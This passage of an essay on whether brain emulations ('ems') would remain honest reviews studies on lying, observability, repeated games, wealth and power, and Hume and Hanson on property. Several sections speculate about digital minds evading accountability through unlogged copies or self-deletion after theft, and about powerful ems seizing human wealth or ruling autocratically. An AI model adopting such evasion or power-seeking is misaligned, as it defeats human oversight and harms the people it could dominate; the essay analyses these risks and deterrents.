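About half the people rolling a die may have lied, but many lied by less than they could have. Someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 5 gains money without making the most suspicious claim. Coin flips don't allow a modest lie, which may be one reason fewer people lied about them. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias in most of their measures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

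Higher stakes made little difference when the lie had no obvious victim. In the studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled, the most a person could gain from a lie ranged from a few cents to $50. Each extra dollar lowered the score by 0.005 in comparisons between studies, but raised it by 0.003 in comparisons between conditions within the same study. The within-study estimate would add 0.15 over $50, which isn't trivial, but two small estimates in opposite directions give little reason to believe that stakes have any effect over this range.

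The sender–receiver game was an exception. Gerlach and colleagues found that senders' rate of lying rose by about one percentage point for each extra dollar they stood to gain, and fell by about one point for each extra dollar the other player stood to lose. They also examined 33 studies that randomly assigned people to a high or a low reward. The higher reward led to more lying only in sender–receiver games, and a bigger increase in the reward didn't produce a bigger increase in lying.

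These results fit reasonably well with the lost-wallet findings. More money in the wallet raised the finder's possible gain and the owner's loss by the same amount, and concern for the owner seems to have outweighed the temptation. In a die-roll task, a bigger lie only takes more from an experimenter's budget, and higher stakes make people neither much more nor much less honest. An em might see very little of the people she could harm, particularly if she handled thousands of accounts a day, so her dishonesty might be more like misreporting a die roll than keeping a wallet. But, as in the market experiments, the stakes were too small to show what an em would do if she needed the money to keep running.

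Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments, with more than 1,600 people, to find out why people tell the truth. In one, participants drew from an urn and earned more for reporting one of two possible results. When the share of high-paying draws in the urn rose from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. The draws were still private and the lie was worth the same amount, but a high report looked less suspicious because high draws were more common. In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could see the true result. People then lied significantly less, even though the procedure protected their anonymity and they could not be punished.

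Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. An em's desire to be honest would not depend on whether anyone could check her claims. Her desire to be seen as honest would strongly motivate her to tell the truth if her operator could look up what she had seen before she made a report. It would motivate her much less if nobody could compare her claims with anything, particularly if most of her rivals were making equally favorable claims.

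### What an audience adds

*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers comparing people whose choices were visible to others with people whose choices were hidden. Visibility made people more pro-social, with an average correlation of 0.141. If half the participants are visible and generosity follows a bell curve, a visible person would be more generous than a hidden one about 58 times in 100.

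The true effect also varied a great deal between studies, with a standard deviation (0.179) larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, being watched would make people less generous in about one setting in five. Bradley and colleagues looked for features of the studies that might explain the variation.

| Condition with the larger effect | Correlation | Condition with the smaller effect | Correlation |
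|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated decisions | 0.269 | A single decision | 0.106 |
| Choices that could affect how others responded | 0.248 | Choices with no such consequences | 0.119 |
| An onlooker with no other role | 0.352 | Only a feeling of being watched | 0.100 |
| Laboratory | 0.170 | Outside the laboratory | 0.077 |

The results for repetition and consequences fit the idea that people behave well partly to earn better treatment later. The result for onlookers doesn't, because they had no part in the game and so couldn't reward anyone. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the intensity of the scrutiny mattered. In one study the onlookers stood directly behind the players. When the researchers put the significant features into a single analysis, only repetition still made a clear difference.

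*Green when seen?* (Lange, Brick and Dewitte, 2020) reports a later, preregistered experiment in which participants chose repeatedly between finishing a laboratory session sooner and saving electricity that a bank of lights would otherwise waste. The presence of real observers had no detectable effect on their choices. This is one experiment on one kind of behaviour, but saving energy in front of other people is the kind of visible good deed that an audience would be expected to encourage.

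If these results carried over to ems, they would become somewhat less generous on average when they lost an audience and somewhat more generous when they gained one. The kind of audience also matters. A log that nobody ever reads gives an em little more than a feeling of being watched, which she would presumably get used to, but if each new client reads the log before hiring her, it repeatedly affects how others treat her. The hidden participants in these studies also lost their audience for only perhaps an hour, and they may still have been acting on everyday habits.

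### When future dealings make cooperation pay

Repetition matters because a partner can respond to cheating the next time. Game theorists study this by having the same two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. Four letters stand for what a player can get in each round:

- T, the temptation, is the payoff for cheating a partner who cooperates.
- R, the reward, is what each player gets if both cooperate.
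- P, the punishment, is what each gets if both cheat.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets for cooperating with a cheat.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. After each round, the same two players meet for another with probability δ, the continuation probability.

Suppose each player adopts a severe rule, which is to cooperate until the other cheats and then to cheat for ever. A player who keeps cooperating gets R now, R again with probability δ, R again with probability δ², and so on. The expected total is R/(1 − δ). A player who cheats gets T now and only P in any later round, for an expected total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

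R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a player gains by cheating once, and the bottom is that gain plus what she loses in each later round because her partner no longer trusts her. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the players have at least a 50% chance of meeting again, the threat of losing her partner's trust is enough to stop a purely selfish player from cheating.

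That is enough if she is confident that her partner will cooperate too. Suppose S = 0 and she thinks her partner either follows the severe rule or always cheats. If she cooperates with a partner who always cheats, she loses a unit in the first round. The last column of the table shows how likely her partner must be to follow the rule before cooperating is worth the risk.

| Continuation probability | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from cheating | Confidence in the partner that she needs |
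|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | No confidence is enough |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 6% |

The totals assume a partner who follows the rule. Just above the threshold, cooperation is possible, but a small doubt about the partner makes cheating the better choice. At 0.9, it can still make sense for a player to start by cooperating with someone she thinks is probably a cheat.

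People in experiments behave roughly as this reasoning predicts. Experimenters can set the continuation probability by having a computer decide at random, after every round, whether a pair plays again. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2018) gathered the data from such experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and found that people cooperate more when the future matters more, and that cooperation is more common where selfish players could sustain it. But passing the threshold isn't enough to make cooperation common. Conditions also have to be good enough that a player needn't be very sure her partner will cooperate, as in the lower rows of the table.

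### A copy without a future and a lineage with one

Suppose an em makes a copy of herself at noon to negotiate with suppliers and will delete it at midnight. The copy has just agreed a deal with a supplier, and there is a 0.3 chance that they will do business again before she is deleted. With the payoffs above, honest dealing is worth 4.3 to her and cheating is worth 5.4, so if she cares only about her own gains, she should cheat. If she knows that this deal is her last, the case for cheating is stronger. If the supplier also knows which deal will be the last, he expects her to cheat in it whatever happens earlier, so he has less reason to behave well in the deal before it, and the same reasoning can continue back to the first deal.

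Now suppose that suppliers treat every copy of this em as the same trading partner. If one copy cheats them, they will never trust another. The chance that a supplier will deal with some member of the lineage again is 0.9, well above the threshold. Honest dealing is then worth 30 to the lineage, and cheating is worth 14.

A gain for the lineage isn't automatically a gain for the copy, because by tomorrow she won't exist to enjoy it. Suppose this is her last deal and she counts each unit that goes to her successors as w units of her own. If she is honest, she gets 3 now and her successors can expect 27 later. If she cheats, she gets 5 and they can expect 9. She does at least as well by being honest if 3 + 27w is at least 5 + 9w, which means w is at least 1/9. She may care about her copies that much even if she wouldn't die for them. People show a similar concern when they protect a family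 firm's good name shortly before retiring, and the copy's successors will resemble her far more than children resemble their parents.

Sharing a reputation has a drawback when the lineage is large. Suppose it has 1,000 active copies and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per day of doing something that looks like cheating, perhaps by mistake. The chance that at least one will do so on a given day is 63 per cent. If clients kept to the severe rule, they would stop dealing with the whole lineage within a few days, however honest its members were, so they would have to forgive some breaches. But then a copy who cheats does less harm to her lineage, and each copy has some reason to hope that her own breach will be forgiven. Large lineages would probably need their own ways of catching and disciplining members, as professional associations do.

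### Complete records, untraceable copies and backups

A good record system could give a single em a lasting reputation, as a shared name does for a lineage. An em who works for a different client every day has a continuation probability of zero with each of them. But if tomorrow's client can read what she did today, the relevant probability is her chance of meeting anyone who will check her record. Records therefore make dealings between strangers resemble dealings between old partners. Credit files and online reviews do some of this for humans, but reviewers describe only what they noticed, whereas a full log would also include anything the em had hoped to hide.

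Records also make mild punishments more effective. In the promise-keeping example, a 0.3 chance of a penalty worth 10 provided a deterrent of 3. If complete records raised the chance to 1, a penalty worth 3 would deter just as well. This would be useful if backups had made deletion a mild penalty. But if backups reduced the penalty from 10 to 2, even certain punishment would provide a deterrent of only 2.

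Backups also raise a problem that better records can't solve. Suppose an em saves herself at nine in the morning, steals from a client at three, transfers the money to her lineage and deletes herself at four. The next day her lineage starts up the nine o'clock backup. The woman who wakes up has never stolen anything and doesn't know about the theft. Punishing her seems unjust, and it may not deter the thief, who had already accepted her own deletion. Taking back the money or refusing to trade with the lineage would work better. Both responses require tracing the theft to the lineage, but neither depends on anyone's fear of death or on deciding whether the backup is guilty.

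An em who wanted to cheat someone without being traced might run a copy of herself on a machine that keeps no log. The copy would have her face, voice and memories, so the victim could recognise her but couldn't prove which version of her had cheated him. A complete record of activity on registered machines could even help her, because it would accurately show the original and all her other copies doing something else at the time.

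Clients could protect themselves by dealing only with ems who can prove which copy they are and show an unbroken log. This would probably be enough to keep ordinary trade honest, because an em needs clients to pay for her hardware and an unidentified copy would find few of them. She would fear exclusion from trade more than a single deletion. This defence wouldn't work against theft, sabotage or blackmail, which don't require the victim to agree to deal with the offender. Complete records would probably make ems more honest traders than humans are, but an unregistered copy could commit other crimes with less risk than any human criminal.

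A record that never expires can remove the incentive to behave well, because the threat of losing a good name restrains only someone who still has one. If every future client will see an em's single breach from forty subjective years ago and turn her away for it, she gains nothing by behaving well after the breach. The severe rule in the repeated game has the same flaw, because after one breach both players cheat forever and both are worse off. Credit agencies delete old defaults after some years, partly to give people who have defaulted a reason to start paying their debts again. Designers of a record system for ems would have to decide which entries to delete.

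### The last days of a virtual world

The repeated-game condition implies that selfish people should stop cooperating as the end of their dealings approaches. Researchers can seldom observe a whole community approaching such an end, but online games occasionally provide an approximation. Before releasing the role-playing game *ArcheAge*, its developers invited players to a series of closed tests. At the end of testing, they deleted everything the players had built up, so in the last few days players knew that neither their achievements nor any in-game penalties would outlast the week.

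*I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analysed 270 million records of player behaviour from the fourth test. It found no general change in behaviour towards the end, though some outliers became more anti-social, for example by killing other players' characters. The clearest change was that players did less to develop their own characters, completing far fewer quests, gaining fewer levels and making fewer changes to their abilities. The title reverses a saying, often attributed to Martin Luther, about planting an apple tree even if the world were to end tomorrow.

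This is the closest thing to evidence about how people behave in a virtual world that is about to end, and it is more encouraging than the repeated-game condition would suggest. Most players apparently saw no point in further self-improvement but didn't treat the end as permission to attack their neighbours. It also hints at a problem other than cheating for someone planning to run copies for a day and then delete them. The copies might stay polite but stop putting effort into anything that would take longer than a day to bring a benefit.

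The comparison has serious limits. Only the characters disappeared, and the players could expect to meet some of the same people when the game was released. Bored players could log off, so those who remained may have been the ones who most enjoyed the company. Attacking another character is also part of the game, and many players wouldn't consider it immoral. They had little to gain from it anyway, since anything they took would vanish within days along with everything else. In contrast, the money that the copy negotiating with suppliers gets by cheating will still be there after midnight for whoever she leaves it to.

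## Wealth and power over others

In a repeated game, the threat of losing a partner's trust keeps a selfish player honest only if she needs that partner. Some people think human decency works the same way. They believe people are kind and fair because they evolved, and still live, among others of roughly equal power, and that this kindness would not last if one person became far stronger than the rest. Digital life could create such an imbalance, since an em with money could run faster than her neighbours and outnumber them with copies of herself.

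The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why equality might matter. With the payoffs used earlier, a selfish player stays honest if the continuation probability is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If she becomes so self-sufficient that she gets 2.8 instead of 1 when cooperation breaks down, her threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.8), or about 0.91. If she is strong enough to take 3.5 from a partner who refuses to cooperate, the threshold is about 1.33. A probability can't exceed 1, so the prospect of future dealings won't keep her honest.

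That calculation covers only selfish players. The claim about decency goes further by implying that care for others and commitment to norms would weaken too. Whether they would depends largely on when equality is supposed to matter. If it mattered only while human instincts were evolving, a faithful copy would keep those instincts however powerful she became, just as she would keep a sense of shame she no longer needed. But if people stay decent only while others can resist them, her decency would decline as her power grew.

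### Hume's powerless creatures

Hume makes a philosophical version of this claim in section III of the second *Enquiry*. He argues that justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises, exists because it is useful and lapses where it is useless. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would claim property, just as nobody owns the air. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, nobody would need promises. In desperate need or danger, the rules also lapse. Survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will save them, and a good man among ruffians may arm himself with anyone's sword. Ordinary life lies between these extremes, with limited goods and limited generosity. Philosophers now call these conditions the circumstances of justice.

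Hume then imagines rational creatures who live among us but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing against our will. Only our compassion and kindness would protect them. In the promise-keeping model, the woman whose motives totalled 12 among her equals would have only the 2 points from care when dealing with people who couldn't hurt her, unless her commitment to the norm extended to them.

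If ems became much faster and more numerous than biological humans, the humans might be the weak creatures Hume described. A human who takes a week to notice and respond to a wrong gives an em running 260 times as fast about five subjective years to prepare. A million such ems would do as much thinking in a calendar year as 260 million people. But humans who controlled the power stations could resist very effectively, unlike Hume's creatures, who cannot resist at all. At first, his description would fit an em better than any human, because her owner could pause her if she complained.

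Hume's argument also covers self-sufficiency. He says that if each human could survive and reproduce alone, they would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. An em who owned her hardware and power supply, and could copy herself, would be nearly this self-sufficient. But she would have grown up among people she needed, so she would start with habits of justice that Hume's solitary being never had reason to form.

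He both predicts which rules would arise between unequal parties and judges which rules would bind them. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the judgement. A Kantian, for example, would not be surprised if the strong were dishonest, but would still say that they owe honesty to anyone who can reason.

### Why an upload might misuse power

Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading* (2023), argues that ems with superhuman abilities could not be trusted, even though they would have human values. He gives Stalin as an example of someone who had human desires but did not care about other people's. Dearnaley grants that most people have a working conscience and a sense of fairness, but points out that societies still need locks and police to restrain people with ordinary abilities. He thinks even a very moral em might become a "micromanaging prescriptive autocrat".

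Dearnaley argues that dictators want more than luxury. They also want admiration and want to make other people live as they think best. A digital dictator might therefore not be satisfied with virtual palaces and servants, even though she could have them without troubling anybody else. Dictators also rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies to be safe without power. Backups could make this danger worse, since a deposed em's enemies could restore her from a file to punish her.

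Dearnaley cites historical evidence that hardly any autocrats have served their citizens well, though he notes that autocrats are "possibly a biased sample". In the discussion below the essay, he suggests that societies have become more equal over the last few centuries because complex technology makes sabotage more effective, so they can no longer sustain a large oppressed class. If so, the weak gained rights partly because their resentment became dangerous, as one would expect from Hume's argument. A commenter doubts that this would help ems, because whoever runs the hardware could switch off the troublemakers or copy them less often.

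Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, suggested in an October 2008 essay why power might make a decent person worse, and the post *Seq Rerun Why Does Power Corrupt* later reopened discussion of it. In his account, ancestors who used power to take more mates and favour their own children left more descendants. But nobody would have given power to anyone who announced such a plan, and people are imperfect liars. Evolution could therefore have favoured people who sincerely believe that the present leaders are corrupt and that the group would be better off under their own rule. These people don't know beforehand that, once in charge, they will enjoy power and feel that they deserve its privileges.

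If Yudkowsky is right, an accurate scan would copy this reaction along with the sincerity. An investigator who questioned the em before the em had power would get honest but misleading answers.

The account is speculative. Yudkowsky acknowledges that hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop any one person from dominating, so our ancestors may have had few chances to abuse power on a large scale. His account also predicts that rulers will indulge themselves and their families, which doesn't describe Stalin well. And Yudkowsky thinks that people can resist the temptation. A commenter on the later post describes how power can also do harm without any special instinct. Rulers act on bad ideas because their subordinates praise those ideas, so it helps to have an official opposition. An em could create this problem for herself by staffing her office with her own copies, who would share her blind spots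 even if none of them meant to flatter her.

### Whether power changes, reveals or attracts

Edge's *Power Tends To Corrupt, And Absolute Power Corrupts Absolutely* takes its title from a line in a letter Lord Acton wrote in 1887. The line does not distinguish between several ways power and bad conduct could be connected. Suppose the treasurer of a club steals from it. Power changed her if she was honest when she took the post and holding it made her care less about the members or about being honest. Power revealed her character if she would always have stolen given a safe opportunity and the post was the first to provide one. Power attracted her if she sought the post because she meant to steal.

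The difference matters when deciding which ems to trust. If power only attracts bad people, choosing office-holders by lot would help a great deal. If power reveals who is bad, testers could put a copy of each candidate in charge of a simulated society and watch how it behaves, provided the copy didn't suspect a test. If power changes people gradually, a short test would miss the problem, and even a carefully chosen em would need limits on her power.

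An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would ask participants whether they wanted power and expose everyone to the same private temptation. They would then randomly give power to some of those who wanted it and some of those who didn't. Later, they would take it away and repeat the temptation.

| Comparison | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|
| People who want power and people who don't, before anyone has it | Power attracts a certain kind of person |
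| People with and without power, chosen by lot, while some hold it | Power changes people or reveals them |
| The same people after the power has gone, facing the same temptation | Power changed them |

If powerful people behaved worse only while they held power, it probably revealed tendencies they already had. But it might instead have changed them in a way that wore off quickly once they lost it.

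According to Dorf on Law's *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016), the psychologist Dacher Keltner finds that considerate people are more likely than bullies to acquire power in many settings, because others willingly give it to them, but that they then become more self-regarding. The political scientist Brian Klaas, in The Art of Manliness' *How Power Corrupts* (2022), stresses that corrupt people are more likely to seek power. Both could be right, since a group can prefer decent candidates even if many of the candidates are not decent. But an em who could afford a thousand copies of herself would gain power without anyone's vote, so other people's preference for decent leaders would not stop her.

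### Are richer people less ethical?

Most of the evidence concerns wealth and social class, which often bring power over others but are distinct from it. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven studies, all of which linked higher class to less ethical behavior. Drivers of newer and more expensive-looking cars were more likely to cut in front of other drivers at a Californian junction and to drive past a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. In a laboratory game, a computer showed each participant five die rolls that always added up to 12, and people who placed themselves higher on the social ladder exaggerated their totals more.

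One of the studies changed how people felt about their rank by having some compare themselves with people at the very bottom of society and others with people at the very top. The experimenter then offered them sweets from a jar supposedly meant for children in a nearby laboratory. Those made to feel superior took 1.17 sweets on average, against 0.60 for the others. The experimenters decided who felt superior, and both groups had the same access to the jar, so the difference can't be explained by selfish people seeking power or by power giving people more opportunity to take things. The result would be evidence that feeling powerful changes people, though the study tested only a brief effect on how many sweets they took.

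Piff and colleagues think favourable attitudes to greed explain part of the class difference. When they asked people to list three benefits of greed, lower-class participants became as willing as upper-class ones to consider stealing or taking bribes at work. They concluded that the classes differ in their default tendencies and not necessarily in their capacity for wrongdoing.

The findings have not held up well. In six of the seven studies, the p-value for the main result was between 0.01 and 0.05, only just within the usual limit. The p-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) note in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* that real effects should mostly produce values below 0.01. The samples were also small. At the pedestrian crossing, only 5 of the 152 cars were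 in the lowest category and 13 in the highest.

Batruch and colleagues repeated 22 studies of social class with 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India, after registering their methods and inviting comments from the original researchers. One was Piff and colleagues' study of a hypothetical job negotiation. Participants played an employer who knew the job would soon disappear, and said how likely they were to tell the candidate. Higher-class participants were slightly *less* likely to deceive in the United States, France and India, and the Swiss result was not statistically significant. The coefficients, which can be read roughly as correlations, were −0.03 in the United States and France and −0.12 in India.

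But the same participants' answers partly supported the unflattering picture of the rich. In the United States, France and India, people of higher class felt more entitled and scored higher on narcissism. These links (up to 0.27) were much stronger than the link between class and deception in the United States and France, but only slightly stronger in India. Feeling that one deserves more than other people evidently doesn't always lead to cheating them. Both measures were self-reported, though, so actual behaviour is a better test.

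In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) put other people's mail through the letterboxes of 360 homes in a Dutch city and counted how many envelopes the households sent on. Half the homes belonged to rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and half to poor ones, with about €27,000. The envelopes were semi-transparent, so the households could see that each held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either a €5 or €20 note or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use.

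| Contents | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 76.7% | 27.8% |
| Transfer card | 85.6% | 47.8% |

The transfer card was worthless to anyone but the grandson, so the gap for those envelopes cannot be due to poor households keeping money they needed. Financial pressure still seems to have mattered, because poor households were about 8 percentage points less likely to return an envelope for each week that had passed since payday, while rich households showed no such trend. After Andreoni and colleagues adjusted for this and for the distance to a postbox, a gap of 31 points remained for the transfer cards. Returning the envelope took only a few minutes, so the experiment cannot show what either group would do when honesty required a greater sacrifice.

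In another version, the researchers offered households €20 to post an envelope. Poor households posted 60 per cent, more than they had returned unpaid, while rich households posted 69 per cent, fewer than they had returned unpaid. The rich households were therefore more willing to do the grandson a favour than to earn €20, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth had made them selfish.

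Andreoni and colleagues place their result alongside earlier work by Martin Korndörfer and colleagues, whose large representative surveys linked higher class with more volunteering, helping and giving to charity. The broadest review is Wu and colleagues' *Social class and prosociality* (2025), which combined 1,106 results from 471 studies. *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke, 2026) gives the average correlation as 0.065, with higher-class people more pro-social. A correlation of that size would explain less than half a per cent of the differences between people in pro-social behaviour.

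Stark and colleagues reanalysed part of this data because they suspected that the average combined two opposite effects. Richer people can afford to give, but poorer people depend more on one another and may feel more obliged to help somebody in front of them. When helping cost money and involved no contact with the recipient, the correlation between class and helping was 0.12. When helping was face to face and cost no money, the correlation was 0.02, which is not reliably different from zero. This pattern fits their explanation, though poorer people did not help more than richer people face to face, as one would expect if dependence had a strong effect.

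It is also unclear whether wealth itself makes people more helpful. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, a field study using lost letters, found that residents of higher-status suburbs helped more, but the difference was linked to education and occupation and not consistently to economic resources. The evidence on inequality is even less settled. Stéphane Côté and colleagues concluded that high inequality makes richer people less generous, Stefan Schmukle and colleagues found no such pattern, and *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* reports the opposite.

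These studies are evidence against the idea that wealth generally makes people behave worse. For ems, they suggest that poverty may be the more immediate danger, since an em on a subsistence wage is always as short of money as a poor household a few weeks after payday. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of great power, because a Dutch millionaire is still subject to the police and cannot pause his neighbours or think 260 times as fast as they do.

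### People given power or money

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues came closer to testing the equal-power claim in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They made some participants leaders, who decided how much money they and their followers received. A leader could choose a division that was good for the group, or one that paid her more but reduced the group's total. They varied how many followers a leader had and how much discretion she had over the payments. In the first study, with 478 participants, more followers and more discretion each led to more selfish decisions.

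A second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish decisions at first, but power still corrupted them. Selfish decisions were most common among leaders with both high power and high testosterone. The testosterone finding comes from a single study, but if it is right, an em's conduct in office might depend partly on how her emulation handled hormones.

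Because the experimenters assigned the power, the results cannot be due to selfish people seeking it. It is harder to tell whether power changed the leaders' values, since more discretion also gave them more ways to act on selfishness they already had. The leaders' growing selfishness looks more like a change, but they may have just learned what they could get away with, as may the diplomats who parked illegally more often the longer they stayed in New York. To find out, researchers would need to see how leaders behaved after losing their power.

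*Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025), however, reports that power did more than status, meaning the respect of others, to promote helpful acts that would bring the helper no gain in status. This may be because power makes people more ready to act on whatever motives they have, including kind ones.

Ryan Dwyer and colleagues studied a sudden gain in wealth in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023). Two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries, with almost no conditions. On average, the recipients spent over $6,400 on purchases that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity. The researchers had asked half of the recipients to share their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. The two groups were about equally generous, although the researchers had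 expected publicity to increase generosity.

This is encouraging evidence about how an em would behave if it suddenly became rich, particularly as the sums were far larger than those in most experiments. But even the private group knew that researchers would learn how they spent the money, and people who have just received a gift from strangers may feel they should share it. The money also gave the recipients no control over anybody, so their generosity doesn't show how they would treat people who could not refuse them.

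### Duties to the powerless

Ordinary morality includes duties to people who cannot retaliate. Most people think it is worse to rob a blind man than a boxer, and they would despise someone who was honest only with those who could hurt him. If a scan copies norms like these, an em would already have a reason to treat weaker people decently. The question is how reliably humans follow such norms when they have overwhelming power.

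Parents' treatment of their children is the best evidence that pro-social norms can survive great power over others. Parents have almost complete control over an infant for years, and most use it to feed and protect the child at considerable sacrifice. But parental love is unusually strong and mostly reserved for one's own family. Even so, societies have needed laws against cruelty and child labour. Children also grow up, so their weakness is temporary. An em's affection for her own biological children would presumably survive the scan, but it would do little to protect strangers.

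The record with animals is much worse. Hume thought that humans plainly stood in the same relation to animals as to his imaginary weak creatures. Many countries punish cruelty to animals, and people spend large sums on their pets, so Hume's duty of "gentle usage" has some force. Yet humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after lives in close confinement. People who love dogs and would never hurt a pig themselves still buy cheap pork. Compassion seems to protect animals mainly when people can see them and being kind takes little sacrifice. Unlike Hume's creatures, animals don't reason or make promises as humans do, but a very fast and capable em might come to see a similar gap between herself and biological humans.

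Conquered peoples were never powerless in Hume's sense, but their conquerors could still treat them as if they were. Hume writes that their superiority over American Indians tempted Europeans to imagine that the Indians were powerless in this way, and "made us throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". His theory implied that humanity should have remained when justice lapsed, but believing themselves superior was enough for Europeans to abandon both.

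The British campaign against slavery is evidence on the other side, because moral concern for the weak had real political effects, though it took decades. In 1792, around 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, although most of them had nothing to fear from enslaved people overseas. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. A large revolt by enslaved people in Jamaica shortly before the act had also made slavery look more dangerous to maintain. The settlement still favoured the strong, since Parliament compensated the slave owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

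Hume's remaining example is women, who he says live in something close to slavery in many nations. He writes that men together are strong enough to maintain this tyranny, but that women are "commonly able to break the confederacy" because individual men love them and listen to them. His explanation is condescending, but he identifies a kind of influence that doesn't depend on force. Biological humans might have similar influence over ems who were their husbands, mothers or friends before the scan, at least for as long as those ties lasted.

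Infants also show that the weak don't always have to defend themselves. A baby can inherit a house, and an uncle who sells it and keeps the money may go to prison, even though the baby can't punish him herself. Other adults, who are as strong as the uncle, enforce her rights. Humans who were powerless against ems could be protected in the same way if enough powerful ems took their side. Their safety would therefore depend heavily on whether ems were divided among themselves and whether any of them still cared about humans.

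## Whether digital persons would respect human property

Even if powerful ems lost interest in human welfare, biological humans might keep what they own. Hanson thinks these humans could live on their assets, as pensioners live on their savings in an economy run by younger people. His argument assumes only that ems depend on the same legal system that protects humans.

### Humans as retirees

Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that humans, who own everything at first, could keep their land, shares and patents after ems had taken all the jobs. He compares them to today's pensioners. Workers could overpower pensioners and share out their savings, but Hanson thinks they refrain partly because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that everyone relies on, and partly because they have personal ties to pensioners. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the passage in a 2016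 review for Econlib.

Hanson admits the comparison is imperfect, because workers expect to become pensioners but ems don't expect to become biological humans. He answers that ems will retire too. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he estimated that a typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human, experience a century in a month and then need to retire. A retired em would be vulnerable much as a human would be, so a working em has reason to uphold rules that protect people who can no longer earn.

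Personal ties look less reliable, because an em running at that speed would wait nearly three subjective years for a next-day reply from her human sister. But a new copy made from the original scan would have memories of the sister as fresh as they were on the day of the scan.

The argument also assumes that ems own property. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson expects the share of income that humans control to fall slowly, while Caplan expects ems to be slaves who own nothing. An enslaved em would have no savings for the law to protect. Her owner's claim to her may be the human property right that matters most to her, and a faithful copy of someone who thinks slavery is wrong would be unlikely to respect it.

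### Shared law and shared values

Hanson had argued more broadly in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that both his students and the experts at a workshop were overlooking the importance of law in dealing with robots. The students wanted future robots to be weak and low in status, and the experts said robots must have the right values. Somebody who has to emigrate, he says, looks for people she can trade with, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence, rather than choosing a country by its citizens' answers to the World Values Survey.

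Hanson wants robots to be productive and law-abiding while they are about as capable as humans. Once they are far more capable, humans are like people choosing a country to retire to, and mainly need their neighbours to respect property. He thinks this could work for a long time if robots use the same law among themselves as they use with humans. He allows that values matter in some cases, since a large group of newcomers might vote to overturn the law, and an unhappy group might revolt.

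*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* raises the objection that a machine that wanted humans to do well would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Hanson argues mainly from feasibility. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he says that enforcing contracts between generations would be easier and safer than proving that artificial minds, and everything they later build, will always have benign values. But faithful ems would start with human values without anyone having to design or prove them, so law would be a second safeguard in case those values faded.

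A commenter on the same post objects that property is only a social convention. If so, Hanson needs to explain why people strong enough to abandon the convention would keep it.

### Why the strong might leave the weak alone

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers an explanation for Hanson's claim, which its author had at first found unlikely. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a weak minority must therefore either defeat the whole group or persuade most of it, measured by power, to change sides at the same time. Recruiting is dangerous because each person approached might report the plot and could face punishment for keeping quiet.

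Joining a plot to rob a minority might not be worthwhile, even if the plot were sure to succeed. Once a majority has robbed one minority, everyone has more reason to expect another such robbery, and some of the robbers will be in the next minority.

A simple calculation shows how far this fear could deter ems from seizing human wealth. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, ems own the rest in equal shares, and ems can seize the humans' wealth and divide it equally at no cost. Each em's wealth then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Suppose also that the seizure creates a chance c that she will later lose everything in the same way. Her expected wealth is (1 − c)/(1 − h) times what she has now, so she gains on average only if c is less than h.

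If humans own 5 per cent of all wealth, an em with a 6 per cent chance of being robbed next would lose on average by seizing it. If humans own 90 per cent, as they might early on, robbing them would make each em ten times richer, and she would gain on average unless her chance of being next were above 90 per cent. The temptation would therefore be greatest at the beginning, although humans would also be best able to resist then. If the human share falls slowly, as Hanson expects, humans become a less attractive target. The calculation leaves out ems who are confident that they will always be in the majority, who would have much less to fear.

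### A small risk repeated a hundred times

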